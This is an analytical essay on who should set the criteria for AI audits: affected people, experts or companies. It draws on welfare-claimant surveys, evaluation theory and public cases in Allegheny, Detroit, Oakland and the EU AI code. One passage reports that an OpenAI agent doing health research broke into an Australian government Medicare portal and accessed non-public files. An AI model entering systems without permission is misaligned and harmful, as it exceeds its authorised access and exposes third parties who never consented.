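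### How well do other people guess?

The best evidence on this comes from research on welfare benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) ran three studies asking 3,249 people in the US and UK whether they would accept faster decisions from an AI system that wrongly rejected more claims than public servants did.

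The first study had 987 US participants, about a fifth of them claimants. Each rated 36 trade-offs in which the AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some gave their own view, while others answered as they thought the other group would. Claimants' own ratings averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to choose the AI by 6.4 points, in effect guessing that claimants felt as they did.

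The second study included 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. This time the researchers paid participants for each accurate guess about the other group. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points. Non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, or who knew current claimants, guessed no more accurately. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no significant effect on their preferences.

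These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, but ordinary polling would hide them. In the US sample, the overall average was about one point from the non-claimants' average but nearly five from the claimants'. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everyone with a stake.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. They also gave accuracy slightly less weight, even though they would suffer the false rejections. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy by a similar amount, so they did not always understand the other group better.

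Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Their study could not identify these things because the researchers had chosen the criteria, speed and accuracy, in advance. Consulting claimants through a survey is enough to correct a wrong guess about how they weigh two known criteria. But if the survey omits the criteria that matter most to them, they need a chance to name their own. That is a reason to involve them earlier, though it doesn't show that their choice should bind anyone.

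### What standard tests leave out

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models, can measure whether a summary is accurate, but not whether staff stop reading the original documents. The paper adds that benchmarks inform minimum standards but rarely define what performance would be adequate in a particular setting. It argues that stakeholders should help set the goals of an evaluation and define the concepts it measures.

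*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn affected people's concerns into evaluation criteria. Evaluators gather concerns through interviews, workshops and documents, define them as concepts, and link each concept to something they can observe. In the paper's example, a publicly owned rail operator wants AI to rank job applicants, and the concern "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?" becomes a question about accountability. The evaluators also look at how the system might influence people. For example, a recruiter short of time may default to the candidates at the top of the list, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

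Local knowledge clearly helps here, but in the example it comes mostly from inside the organisation. Three of the four sample concerns are about the operator's own staff, and the interviews that establish the evaluation's purpose are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Holmes and colleagues list potentially affected individuals among the people to include. But they also allow a language model to stand in for stakeholders when direct engagement is difficult, while warning that it will usually miss informal knowledge. The UK study, in which people paid to guess claimants' views still got them wrong, gives some reason to distrust an untested substitute for the affected people. Participants have input into the evaluation under this method, but the organisation still decides whether to deploy the system.

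Zahra, Sk and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, treat participation as necessary for a valid test. They examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of factual knowledge, and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 asked when a municipality was founded, and they traced those 117 to one contributor. Counting questions by country would therefore make the benchmark look more international than it is. They also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. English prompts made up 76.3% of the data, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

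These figures are good evidence of narrow coverage but weaker evidence for letting affected people set the criteria, since researchers found the problem by counting and a developer could fix much of it by recruiting more varied contributors. Zahra and colleagues make a better argument about the rules of the test. SimpleQA accepts only questions with a single indisputable answer, so adding more countries would still leave out contested or orally transmitted history. People from those places could challenge that rule if they had a say in writing it.

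### From a say to a veto

Most of this evidence supports consulting affected people, and some of it supports giving them a share in choosing the criteria. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) argues that stakeholders should be able to "define and negotiate together what fairness means". One practical reason to make their role binding is that a company can ignore advice from the public, just as each consultant could ignore the model of care that Lennan's chemotherapy staff had agreed on.

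Bondi and colleagues come close to giving the community a veto. If the community determines whether a system does good, a system it rejects has failed the evaluation, although a company might still deploy it. Guba and Lincoln's consensus rule, by contrast, treats the system's owner as a stakeholder too, so the lender can block an unfavourable finding just as refused applicants can block a favourable one.

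Giving the veto to affected people alone would avoid that problem but create another, because affected people often have opposing interests. In the simulation of the health algorithm, about 29 of every 100 automatically filled places went from White patients to sicker Black patients. Both groups are affected by the algorithm, so if either could veto a change of criteria, the patients who stood to lose their places could have kept the cost target in use. A veto over the original deployment would not have locked in the cost target, but using it would have left patients with the hospital's previous selection method, which might have been no fairer.

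## The case for criteria fixed before the audit

Someone can accept that patients and benefit claimants know things experts miss, and still deny that these groups should set the criteria for an evaluation. A doctor needs to hear about a patient's symptoms but doesn't negotiate the diagnosis. Several evaluation theorists take roughly this view, and there are further reasons for it in AI audits that don't depend on any theory of knowledge.

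### Criteria as something to discover

In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped establish evaluation as a discipline, argues that evaluators discover criteria rather than negotiate them. He thinks the word "good" has little content of its own. People learn separately what makes a good apple (no worms, no bruises) and what makes a good clinic, and they need specialist knowledge to judge anything complicated. He also thinks the relevant qualities depend on what users need. Consumer magazines, for example, judge products by buyers' needs, whatever the manufacturer intended. If both premises hold, anyone who understands lending and borrowers can work out the criteria for a good credit-scoring system, and negotiation between the parties adds nothing.

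Scriven ranks personal preferences as the least important kind of value for a professional evaluator. He doesn't dismiss them, since we can check whether someone sincerely holds a preference, but a conclusion that rests on preferences applies only to the people who have them. If twelve applicants agree that they would accept more errors for faster decisions, the auditor has learned only what those twelve applicants would accept.

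These arguments don't justify criteria that a company picks for itself. Scriven is just as scathing about evaluations that check whether a programme reached its own goals. A programme may reach a goal only because it was set too low, and the goal may be immoral or irrelevant to the people the programme was supposed to help. The hospital algorithm met its goal of predicting cost, but patients needed help according to how sick they were.

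Guba and Lincoln would reply that needs are constructions too. But even without relativism, one can object that needs conflict. At the hypothetical lender, creditworthy applicants need loans, people who would default need protection from debts they can't repay, and the lender's creditors need their money back. An auditor who knows all this has a list of criteria but doesn't know their relative importance.

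Scriven partly concedes the point. He likes to report a profile, with a separate grade for each criterion, because the weights needed for a single overall grade are sometimes "extremely difficult to justify". He says an evaluator who has to name one winner should usually look to the priorities of the relevant consumers, users or voters. That gives affected people some influence over the verdict, but the evaluator uses their priorities as data and doesn't negotiate with them.

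Scriven's view of bias is closer to Guba and Lincoln's than their language suggests. Scriven grants that individuals are biased, but denies that this makes a group with a wide range of political and ethical views incapable of objective claims. Guba and Lincoln likewise rely on many stakeholders to challenge errors. Scriven considers a claim that survives the challenge probably true, while Guba and Lincoln consider it only a better-informed construction than the last one.

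### Judging your own work

Daniel Stufflebeam, another leading evaluation theorist, was more concerned with who judges. In 1993 David Fetterman, then president of the American Evaluation Association, introduced empowerment evaluation, which lets people evaluate their own programmes. Stufflebeam replied in 1994, calling some popular ideas of evaluation "inadequate philosophically, theoretically, and practically" (quoted in *The Debate*, Fetterman's online record of the dispute). He defended "objectivist" evaluation, which aims for conclusions that are correct whatever the reader's point of view.

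He assumes that an evaluation should give outsiders a judgment of merit they can rely on, and that people who control the judgment of their own work can't provide one. On those assumptions, whatever they produce, however useful, is not an evaluation. In a later book, quoted in *Neither too narrow nor too broad*, Stufflebeam and Shinkfield praise the aim of training disadvantaged groups but insist that empowering them "to do their own evaluation is not evaluation".

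Scriven agreed with much of this, though more warmly. In *Empowerment evaluation 21 years later* (Scriven, 2017), he acknowledges that staff know more than anyone about how a programme operates, and that outsiders often can't access this knowledge. But staff are also judging their own efforts, usually for the first time, guided by an enthusiast who may lead them away from tougher checks such as evaluation by an external team.

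In *Response to Lee Sechrest's Book Review*, Fetterman answers that empowerment evaluation is no more open to abuse than any other kind. Sechrest had also objected that a programme can please its recipients without doing them lasting good. On bias, Fetterman and Wandersman argue in *Celebratory reflections appreciations clarifications and comments* (2017) that participants are honest because they want their programmes to work. That may be true of volunteers at a youth club, but it is hard to assume the same of a company that will lose a product if it fails the audit.

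Part of the quarrel was about purpose. In *Celebrating the 21st anniversary of empowerment evaluation with our critical friends* (2017), Fetterman and Wandersman credit another evaluator, Chelimsky, with clarifying that some people were arguing about accountability while others were talking about helping programmes develop. Stufflebeam's objection is strongest when the purpose is accountability, as it is in a behaviour audit.

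Constructivist evaluation is less vulnerable to this problem, because the negotiators include a programme's critics and victims as well as its staff. Scriven himself complains that the usual participatory models leave out consumers and other affected groups. But constructivist evaluation still gives the system's owner a veto over unfavourable findings.

### The realist objection

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out another alternative in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation* and restated it in *Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004). They objected that conventional experiments, which compare people who received a programme with people who didn't, strip out context. In their model, as quoted in TASO's *Realist Evaluation*, "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". For example, if a lender starts to explain its refusals, the explanations might lead to many successful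 appeals in a city with free legal advice and hardly any elsewhere. A realist evaluator would try to find out why.

On this view, stakeholders' beliefs are evidence about a programme, but the programme has its effects whether or not anyone believes in them. Carpenter, in *Bridging the gap between collaborative and realist evaluation*, uses this point to criticise Guba and Lincoln. Carpenter thinks their approach has much to offer but risks lapsing into relativism, and wants evaluators to go beyond stakeholders' perspectives to findings that others can verify.

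Guba and Lincoln could answer that the evaluator's theory is one more construction, and their method gives it "no special privilege". They would have some grounds for suspicion, because in most realist evaluations the evaluator is in charge and decides how to collect the data, which creates an imbalance of power (Manzano, 2024).

Realism gives auditors a good reason to check what stakeholders say. It gives them much less reason to rely on a single fixed test, because realists expect the same programme to have different results in different places. The critics of constructivism also disagree with one another. Scriven thinks the realist approach confuses evaluation with explanation, and points out that people evaluated aspirin for fifty years without knowing how it worked. Similarly, an auditor can show that a lender's system approves fewer people in group B without knowing why.

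### Comparing one system with another

Scriven writes in *Evaluation* (2001) that an evaluator sometimes only has to measure performance against an established standard, as in the high jump. Regulators would like AI audits to work this way. They want to know which of two lenders treats applicants more equally, and whether last month's software update made either of them worse. If one lender's stakeholders chose equal opportunity, the other's chose demographic parity, and both lenders passed their audits, the results would not answer either question.

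Guba and Lincoln accept that their method can't support such comparisons, but the problem comes from negotiating locally. Stakeholders from across a country could negotiate one set of criteria for every lender, though this would lose some local knowledge. Alternatively, lenders could standardise their measurements and leave the criteria to each community. If every lender published how many people in each group applied, how many it approved and how many of those repaid, anyone could compare approval rates and results on the outcome test, whichever metric each community used to decide a pass.

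Fixed criteria don't guarantee comparability. Scriven observes that a score of 86% can mean different things depending on how hard the test was, so an AI developer could keep the same threshold while the test got easier. He also separates ranking from grading. The best system in a ranking may still have negligible merit, so a regulator who needs to know whether it is good enough has to grade it against an outside standard.

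### Fitting the criteria to the results

The hypothetical lender's approval ratio was 0.79. If the parties negotiate after seeing that figure, the lender can argue for a threshold of 0.75, or for equal opportunity, a criterion it passes. A campaigner can insist on demographic parity with a threshold of 0.8. Both can give respectable reasons, but nobody can tell whether they would have given the same reasons before seeing the results.

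When there are many metrics to choose from, luck alone may provide a pass. Suppose an unfair system has a 5% chance of passing any one metric by luck, and that the metrics are independent. Its chance of passing at least one of *k* metrics is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 14% for three metrics and 64% for 20, roughly the number in popular use. Real fairness metrics aren't independent, because they draw on the same decisions, so the true figure would differ. Still, a company that can choose its metric afterwards has more chances to pass.

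Scriven similarly criticizes "grading on the curve", where a teacher sets the pass mark according to how the class performed. He calls the practice self-contradictory, since students who fail may have done acceptable work. The reverse can happen in AI, where unacceptable systems can pass if an auditor sets the threshold at whatever current systems achieve.

This argument is a serious objection to Guba and Lincoln's procedure, which allows the list of claims, concerns and issues to change as the evaluation proceeds. They allow this because people learn things during an evaluation, and the criterion that matters most may be one that nobody thought of at the start. For example, a test fixed in advance on cost could have missed the hospital algorithm's bias. Auditors can allow for this by keeping the original verdict, publishing whatever else they found beside it, and applying any new criterion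 from the next audit onwards, a rule that negotiators can follow as easily as regulators can.

### Rights that nobody else can give away

A right is of little use if other people can bargain it away. Suppose a group of 12 benefit claimants agrees to give up the right to appeal to a human in return for faster payments. Most claimants might gain, but the few whom the system wrongly rejects would lose their remedy, and the 12 had no authority to give it up on their behalf.

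Guba and Lincoln can reply that their method depends on consensus, so a majority can't outvote a minority. This protects a minority that takes part in the negotiation and is prepared to hold out, but not people whose representatives concede too much. A group that withholds its agreement may also just leave the existing system running.

Scriven calls a requirement of this kind a "bar", a minimum on one criterion that no score on another can make up for. An AI system that denied people a right would fail, however fast or accurate it was. Scriven also warns evaluators to apply bars very carefully, because a single one can eliminate an otherwise excellent candidate.

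Rights limit what the parties may agree to, but a right to equal treatment still needs a metric, and somebody has to decide which interests count as rights. The usual answer is to defer to the law, which is less fixed than the argument implies. When the US consumer finance regulator removed its effects test in April 2026, loan applicants lost a protection that no stakeholder negotiation had altered.

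### People outside the negotiation

Consent can justify imposing a risk only on the people who gave it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed non-public files. The agent was doing a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Australian government had not agreed to this risk, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify it until 10 September, 84 days later.

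An agent with internet access can affect almost anyone, and an evaluator could not have known beforehand to invite this agency. Guba and Lincoln would say that the evaluator should have looked for the people affected, and they recommend continuing the search throughout the evaluation, but that may only identify the victims after the harm. A general rule against entering computer systems without permission protects people even if nobody has identified them.

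A national cybersecurity agency could represent some of the people who are absent, much as Guba and Lincoln's evaluator reconstructs the views of people who stay away. Such a representative can raise objections but can't consent for everyone else. The parties to a negotiation therefore can't approve serious risks to outsiders, although they may still demand more protection than the general rule provides.

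### Harms outside anyone's experience

People who help to set criteria draw largely on what has happened to them, which makes them poor guides to rare events. Suppose a system seriously harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a group of *n* randomly chosen users includes anyone it has harmed is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a system harms one person in 10,000, four circles of 12 people chosen at random have about a 0.5% chance of including a victim. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 people. Constructivist evaluators would do better, because they search for victims instead of choosing people at random. But victims may not know that the system was responsible, and if the harm hasn't happened yet, there are no victims to find.

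If each test case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a fault, an audit of 3,000 cases would miss it about 74% of the time, whoever had chosen the criteria. Experts have an advantage when they can reason about causes and then look for the conditions in which a system might fail. For rare harms, Pawson and Tilley's interest in mechanisms is therefore more useful than Scriven's example of aspirin. People could judge aspirin by observing large numbers of patients, but studying catastrophes that way would mean letting them happen.

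Experts can brief the other participants, but how much risk to accept is a question of values. A specialist who estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 has not shown that this risk is acceptable. Participants may give too little weight to a harm they have never seen when the benefit is immediate. This is one reason for developers and legislators to set limits on dangerous capabilities before any negotiation starts.

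### Fixed in advance, but by whom?

The case for fixing criteria before an audit is easy to mistake for a case against letting affected people help to choose them. These are separate decisions:

| | Affected people help to choose | Affected people have no part |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Stakeholders agree on a metric and threshold, and the auditor then runs the test | A company chooses its own metric and threshold, and then tests its system |
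| During or after testing | Stakeholders revise the criteria as results arrive, as Guba and Lincoln allow | An auditor looks at the results and then picks a metric |

The risk of fitting criteria to results is a reason to fix the criteria before the audit, but not a reason to set them without negotiation. For example, a lender's stakeholders could agree in writing on an approval ratio of at least 0.8, measured over six months of decisions, with at least 500 applicants in each group. They could leave a copy with someone outside the negotiation and agree that any changes will apply only to the following audit.

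Negotiating early also gives people more reason to argue about what is fair, provided they don't know how the system will score and so can't tell which metric suits them. The lender often will know, because it can try each metric on its own records before the first meeting. If it shares those records, everyone else can fit their criteria to the results too. The parties could avoid this by negotiating before the lender builds or buys the system, but few future applicants would know at that stage that they had anything to negotiate about.

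## The case that the stronger party will control the negotiation

Critics of participation think that advantages like the hypothetical lender's head start on the metrics decide most negotiations over AI systems. They argue that when a company or public agency negotiates with people it has power over, it gets what it wanted anyway and can then cite the negotiation as proof that everyone agreed.

Capture is control of a process by the party it is supposed to check. The lender could gain this control in four ways. It could control membership by inviting borrowers it has approved and leaving out the people it refused. It could control the agenda by letting participants choose between metrics but refusing to discuss whether software should judge loan applications at all. It controls the information, because only it knows how many applicants in each group it approved and how many of them repaid.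 And if it keeps the record, it can write that participants "asked for clearer communication" when they had asked it to scrap the system.

A stronger party can get its way without capturing the negotiation. If a lender shows applicants accurate figures and they change their minds, it has persuaded them. Showing that weaker parties usually lose is therefore not enough to establish capture. A critic also has to identify how the stronger party got its way and give some reason to think the result would have been different if it had not used those means.

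### An old complaint about participation

Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation," published in 1969 during US urban renewal and the civil rights movement, has eight rungs, rising from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) interpret the bottom rungs as what institutions do to participation when they keep the power to define it. The top rung requires a community to hold authority independently of the institution. Their example is UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian project on workplace technology in which a trade union backed the workers and which produced a legal agreement.

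*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) summarises two papers from 2022 that applied similar criticism to machine learning. Sloane and co-authors distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone paid to label images for an AI system participates as work, but decides nothing about what the system is for. Birhane and co-authors (2022) separate participation that improves an algorithm's performance from participation that improves the design process or lets a group explore what it wants. They also found no consensus on the minimum standards for a participatory process, so almost any process can be called participatory.

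Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. Some used proxies for stakeholders, including algorithms. The researchers often wanted to hand over more power but lacked the time or money. This qualifies the theory of capture, because a short deadline can produce the same weak participation as a company determined to keep control.

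### Who gets invited

Commercial developers have more at stake. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. In the survey, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people in its development. At least about two-thirds of the practitioners who knew of affected non-users had therefore left them out. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Expecting a system to affect a group made no statistically significant difference to whether practitioners involved that group.

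In the survey, 44% of respondents said the development team was one of the main groups deciding how far to involve outsiders, and 35% each named senior executives and the legal team. Management had also usually set the agenda. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected people to decide what a system was for. The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which tend to come after the main decisions. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

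Kallina and colleagues reviewed published guidance from 29 organisations outside the private sector, and 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power. But only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders.

The percentages are only a rough guide to the industry, because 99 of the 130 respondents came from a paid online panel and the rest from the researchers' networks. The survey also concerns product development, where companies seldom promise to let the public check their work, so leaving people out is not necessarily capture. But if the same companies chose the participants in an audit, they would probably choose customers and few others.

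### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena examine what happens after an institution has asked for people's views. They take the idea of legibility from James Scott, who described how states simplify social life into categories that officials can administer. An agency that has to prove it consulted the public will record whatever fits its forms, such as attendance figures and coded feedback. Pandey and Saxena argue that these forms have no place for the input that would limit the agency most, including demands that it not deploy the system at all, a problem they call the legibility trap.

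The stronger party can control the negotiation without acting in bad faith. An official could report every meeting accurately and still leave out the main objection because the template had no heading for it. A law requiring participation might not help either, since the agency would then need records to prove that it had complied.

To test the idea, Pandey and Saxena used critical discourse analysis, which treats the wording and structure of a text as evidence about power. They collected 22 documents, which included contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances: eight about a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven about police facial recognition in Detroit and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland, California. In each document, the researchers looked at whether residents' views were quoted, paraphrased, presented as statistics or left out, and where they appeared.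 They noted the words that officials used for residents' contributions and for their own decisions. They also looked for things residents had said elsewhere that the document omitted.

Their worked example comes from Allegheny County's public FAQ, where the county wrote that community engagement "has been a priority" and that it had held six project meetings. The county is the subject of the sentence, and it offers the number of meetings as evidence without reporting what anyone at them said.

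### Allegheny: service providers in place of families

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk, and staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate. The county's process evaluation lists caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among the stakeholders who took part in developing the tool. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the families appear as participants.

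One topic at the community meetings was whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned. In a 2019 study by Brown and four co-authors, affected families raised a more basic objection to the treatment of poverty as a defect in the family. Pandey and Saxena found no county document that considered this objection as a question about the tool's design, even to reject it.

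An outside ethics review also passed over the families' question of whether a county should treat signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, wrote that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. They had made predictive accuracy the criterion, and no accuracy score can settle the families' question. The county did later examine racial disparities in which reports staff investigated. Its evaluators could handle that issue because they had a metric for equal treatment of two groups, but they had no metric for what the families were asking.

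This is good evidence of what the county wrote down, but weaker evidence of what happened in its meetings. The FAQ describes only three of the six as sessions for key external stakeholders, so parents may have attended the others, and the advocacy groups may have argued the families' case. The comparison between official and community accounts is also uneven, because Pandey and Saxena say they included a community-produced document for each case but list none for Allegheny. The families' objection comes from the 2019 study.

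Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also lead author of the county's report on how the models were developed. So at least one person close to the project knew about the families' objection three years after the launch. Pandey and Saxena still found no sign of the objection in the county's 2024 evaluation, and a lack of information can't fully explain why it was missing.

### Detroit: a hearing after the purchase

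Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017, without public input or the city council's approval, and added the technology to a camera programme called Project Green Light. Civil rights groups campaigned against it at several council hearings. On 29 September 2020, Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly White cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councillor, James Tate, justified his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools".

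Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference among several, which the others could then outweigh. They draw on the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony, which fits an institution's categories, and witnessing, which conveys a harm that those categories can't describe. But victims of crime are affected too, and elected councillors who side with them after hearing both groups have not obviously done anything wrong. The paper's source for the hearing is a report by the radio station WDET, which can't establish everything that councillors said in reply to Petty or what the city's minutes recorded.

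The case for capture through the agenda is stronger. By the 2020 vote, the police had held the contract for three years, so councillors were deciding whether to take a tool away from officers, which is politically harder than declining to buy it.

In 2021, after years of campaigning, the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would define those circumstances themselves and the council would approve them in closed session. The exception gave the police a large say in when the ordinance's requirements applied.

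Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena see this as evidence of a separate harm, in which repeated failure to respond wears down people's capacity to act politically. One campaigner's remark is weak evidence for that theory, but it is still a reason to count the time and effort that a negotiation requires from people who may gain nothing.

### Oakland: the right to be heard first

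Residents of Oakland had a much stronger position. After a campaign against a planned surveillance centre at the port, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under its surveillance ordinance, the council may approve a new technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The police therefore can't get the technology unless the council acts, whereas the police in Detroit got theirs in 2017 without any council action.

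Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions. The ordinance had given the city a binding way to refuse before any consultation began. A body independent of the police reviewed the technology, and the police had to justify it and account each year for its use. All four conditions came from political organising that had built legal authority outside the police department.

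The commission was weakest at getting information. A lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of breaking the ordinance by failing to hand over documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue the missing records. It also had trouble filling its seats. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September shows two of the nine as vacant.

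A dispute over police cameras soon showed the limits of the commission's authority. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a plan to use 290 automated licence-plate readers made by Flock Safety, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. A council committee then split 2–2, and many people expected an amended plan to return to that committee. Another committee instead sent it to the full council, which heard 145 speakers in December and approved it 7–1.

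The "binding no" that Pandey and Saxena describe in Oakland's ordinance belonged to the council. The commission had a right to be heard first, which is valuable but much weaker than a veto. Its objections may have had some effect, since councillors added further safeguards against sharing data outside California and a plan for five independent compliance audits over two years.

The annual report that the ordinance requires from the police department also gave residents facts they could use. It recorded about 638 million licence-plate captures in 2025, as a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer explained in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). He had confirmed with the police that the city had still not signed the contract by August 2026, and he speculated that the cameras were running under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. If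 so, the police have kept the cameras without the contract to which the council attached its audits.

### What the documents leave out

Pandey and Saxena chose documents to see how institutions treat participation once they write it down. Interviews would have shown only what officials believed they had done. But documents can't show what people said off the record, or whether an official who heard an objection quietly changed the design. They also can't show that a fuller record would have led to a different decision, since Detroit's council, for example, could have printed all of Petty's speech and still voted the same way.

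The coding involves a good deal of judgement, especially about what a document leaves out. Both researchers read all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't report how often they disagreed. They recommend that future studies use explicit rules, more coders and a larger set of documents.

Their theory can also explain away contrary results too easily. They attribute failed participation to the trap, and when participation partly succeeds, as in Oakland, they conclude that the trap has moved to another part of the institution. They do accept that they would be wrong if a well-designed process gave a community real accountability over a public AI system without any external legal authority, but they found no such case in the research they reviewed. One case to check is Amsterdam, where representatives of welfare claimants opposed a fraud-detection model that the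 city later dropped.

### Writing the rules with the companies they bind

The European Union recently tried negotiation on a much larger scale, for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many different tasks. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the code as a voluntary tool to help developers meet their legal duties on safety, transparency and copyright. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia took part.

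The companies that develop the models were a small minority, and Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed them. But a group's size is a poor measure of its influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The organisation researched it with LobbyControl, and both campaign against corporate lobbying. They found that developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups, while about 350 other organisations could not. Insiders said those organisations never received the promised minutes.

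The rest of the process was more restrictive. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through an app and couldn't unmute themselves. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but didn't get one, so she copied names from her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

The European Commission said it invited developers to separate workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a sensible reason to ask them whether a proposed test is feasible, but it doesn't explain why nobody else could read the minutes.

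The role of outside consultants was also disputed. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the Commission. All three consultancies had business links with large technology companies, and Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such links don't automatically amount to a conflict, though they could compromise the consultants. Anyone who summarises hundreds of submissions can influence which arguments the drafters notice, even unintentionally.

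The best evidence that lobbying changed the code concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones, and the third draft made that change. But it may have had causes other than the workshops. The companies also argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act, the US government was pressing the Commission to relax its rules, and the Commission had become keener on deregulation. Any of these might have persuaded the drafters even if every meeting had been open to everyone.

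Civil society participants had different experiences. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, praised the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* and thanked them for a civil society workshop in March 2025, but still criticised the text. CAIDP, a digital policy group, belonged to three working groups but thought the third draft had moved away from "the spirit of the EU AI Act". The March workshop took place after that draft, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told participants there that only minor changes were still possible. The chairs may well have listened courteously, but participants could change little by that stage.

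Developers also had power outside the four routes because they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. A voluntary code that no major developer signs achieves little, so the drafters had a strong reason to keep developers satisfied. By contrast, when Reporters Without Borders walked out, the process continued with one fewer critic.

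Under the US Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can bring together representatives of the interests a rule will affect and seek consensus on a draft before it asks the public for comments. Supporters hoped this would produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found that it had neither saved much time nor reduced litigation. Philip Harter, an early advocate of the procedure, disputed his analysis. Coglianese's findings cast doubt on one promised benefit of negotiation, that people will accept a rule more readily if they helped to write it. They don't show that powerful interests captured the committees, because he was measuring delay and lawsuits.

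### Capture without negotiation

Defenders of negotiation can reply that companies also capture experts. Independent experts wrote the EU code, so if companies weakened it, they did so by influencing those experts, and fewer people would have objected if civil society had been left out. In Allegheny, professional ethicists adopted the county's own criterion of accuracy. Formal technical standards are also open to suspicion of capture. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the Ombudsman is investigating how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when it develops AI standards, although an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing.

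All four routes lead to experts as well as to negotiators:

| Route | How a company might capture a negotiation | How it might capture expert-set criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | It suggests which members of the public should attend | It employs, funds or nominates the experts |
| Agenda | It offers a choice of metrics for a system it has already decided to use | It persuades experts to treat the system's purpose as settled |
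| Information | It alone knows how the system scores on each metric | It supplies the data and technical advice on which experts rely |
| Record | It summarises the meeting without the outright opposition | It presents a choice of values as a technical specification |

None of these studies tested both methods on the same system, so they can't show which one companies capture more often. A company that influences a national standard has to succeed only once, and every audit under that standard then repeats the mistake. Capturing a hundred local negotiations would take more work, but each group of residents would have fewer resources to resist.

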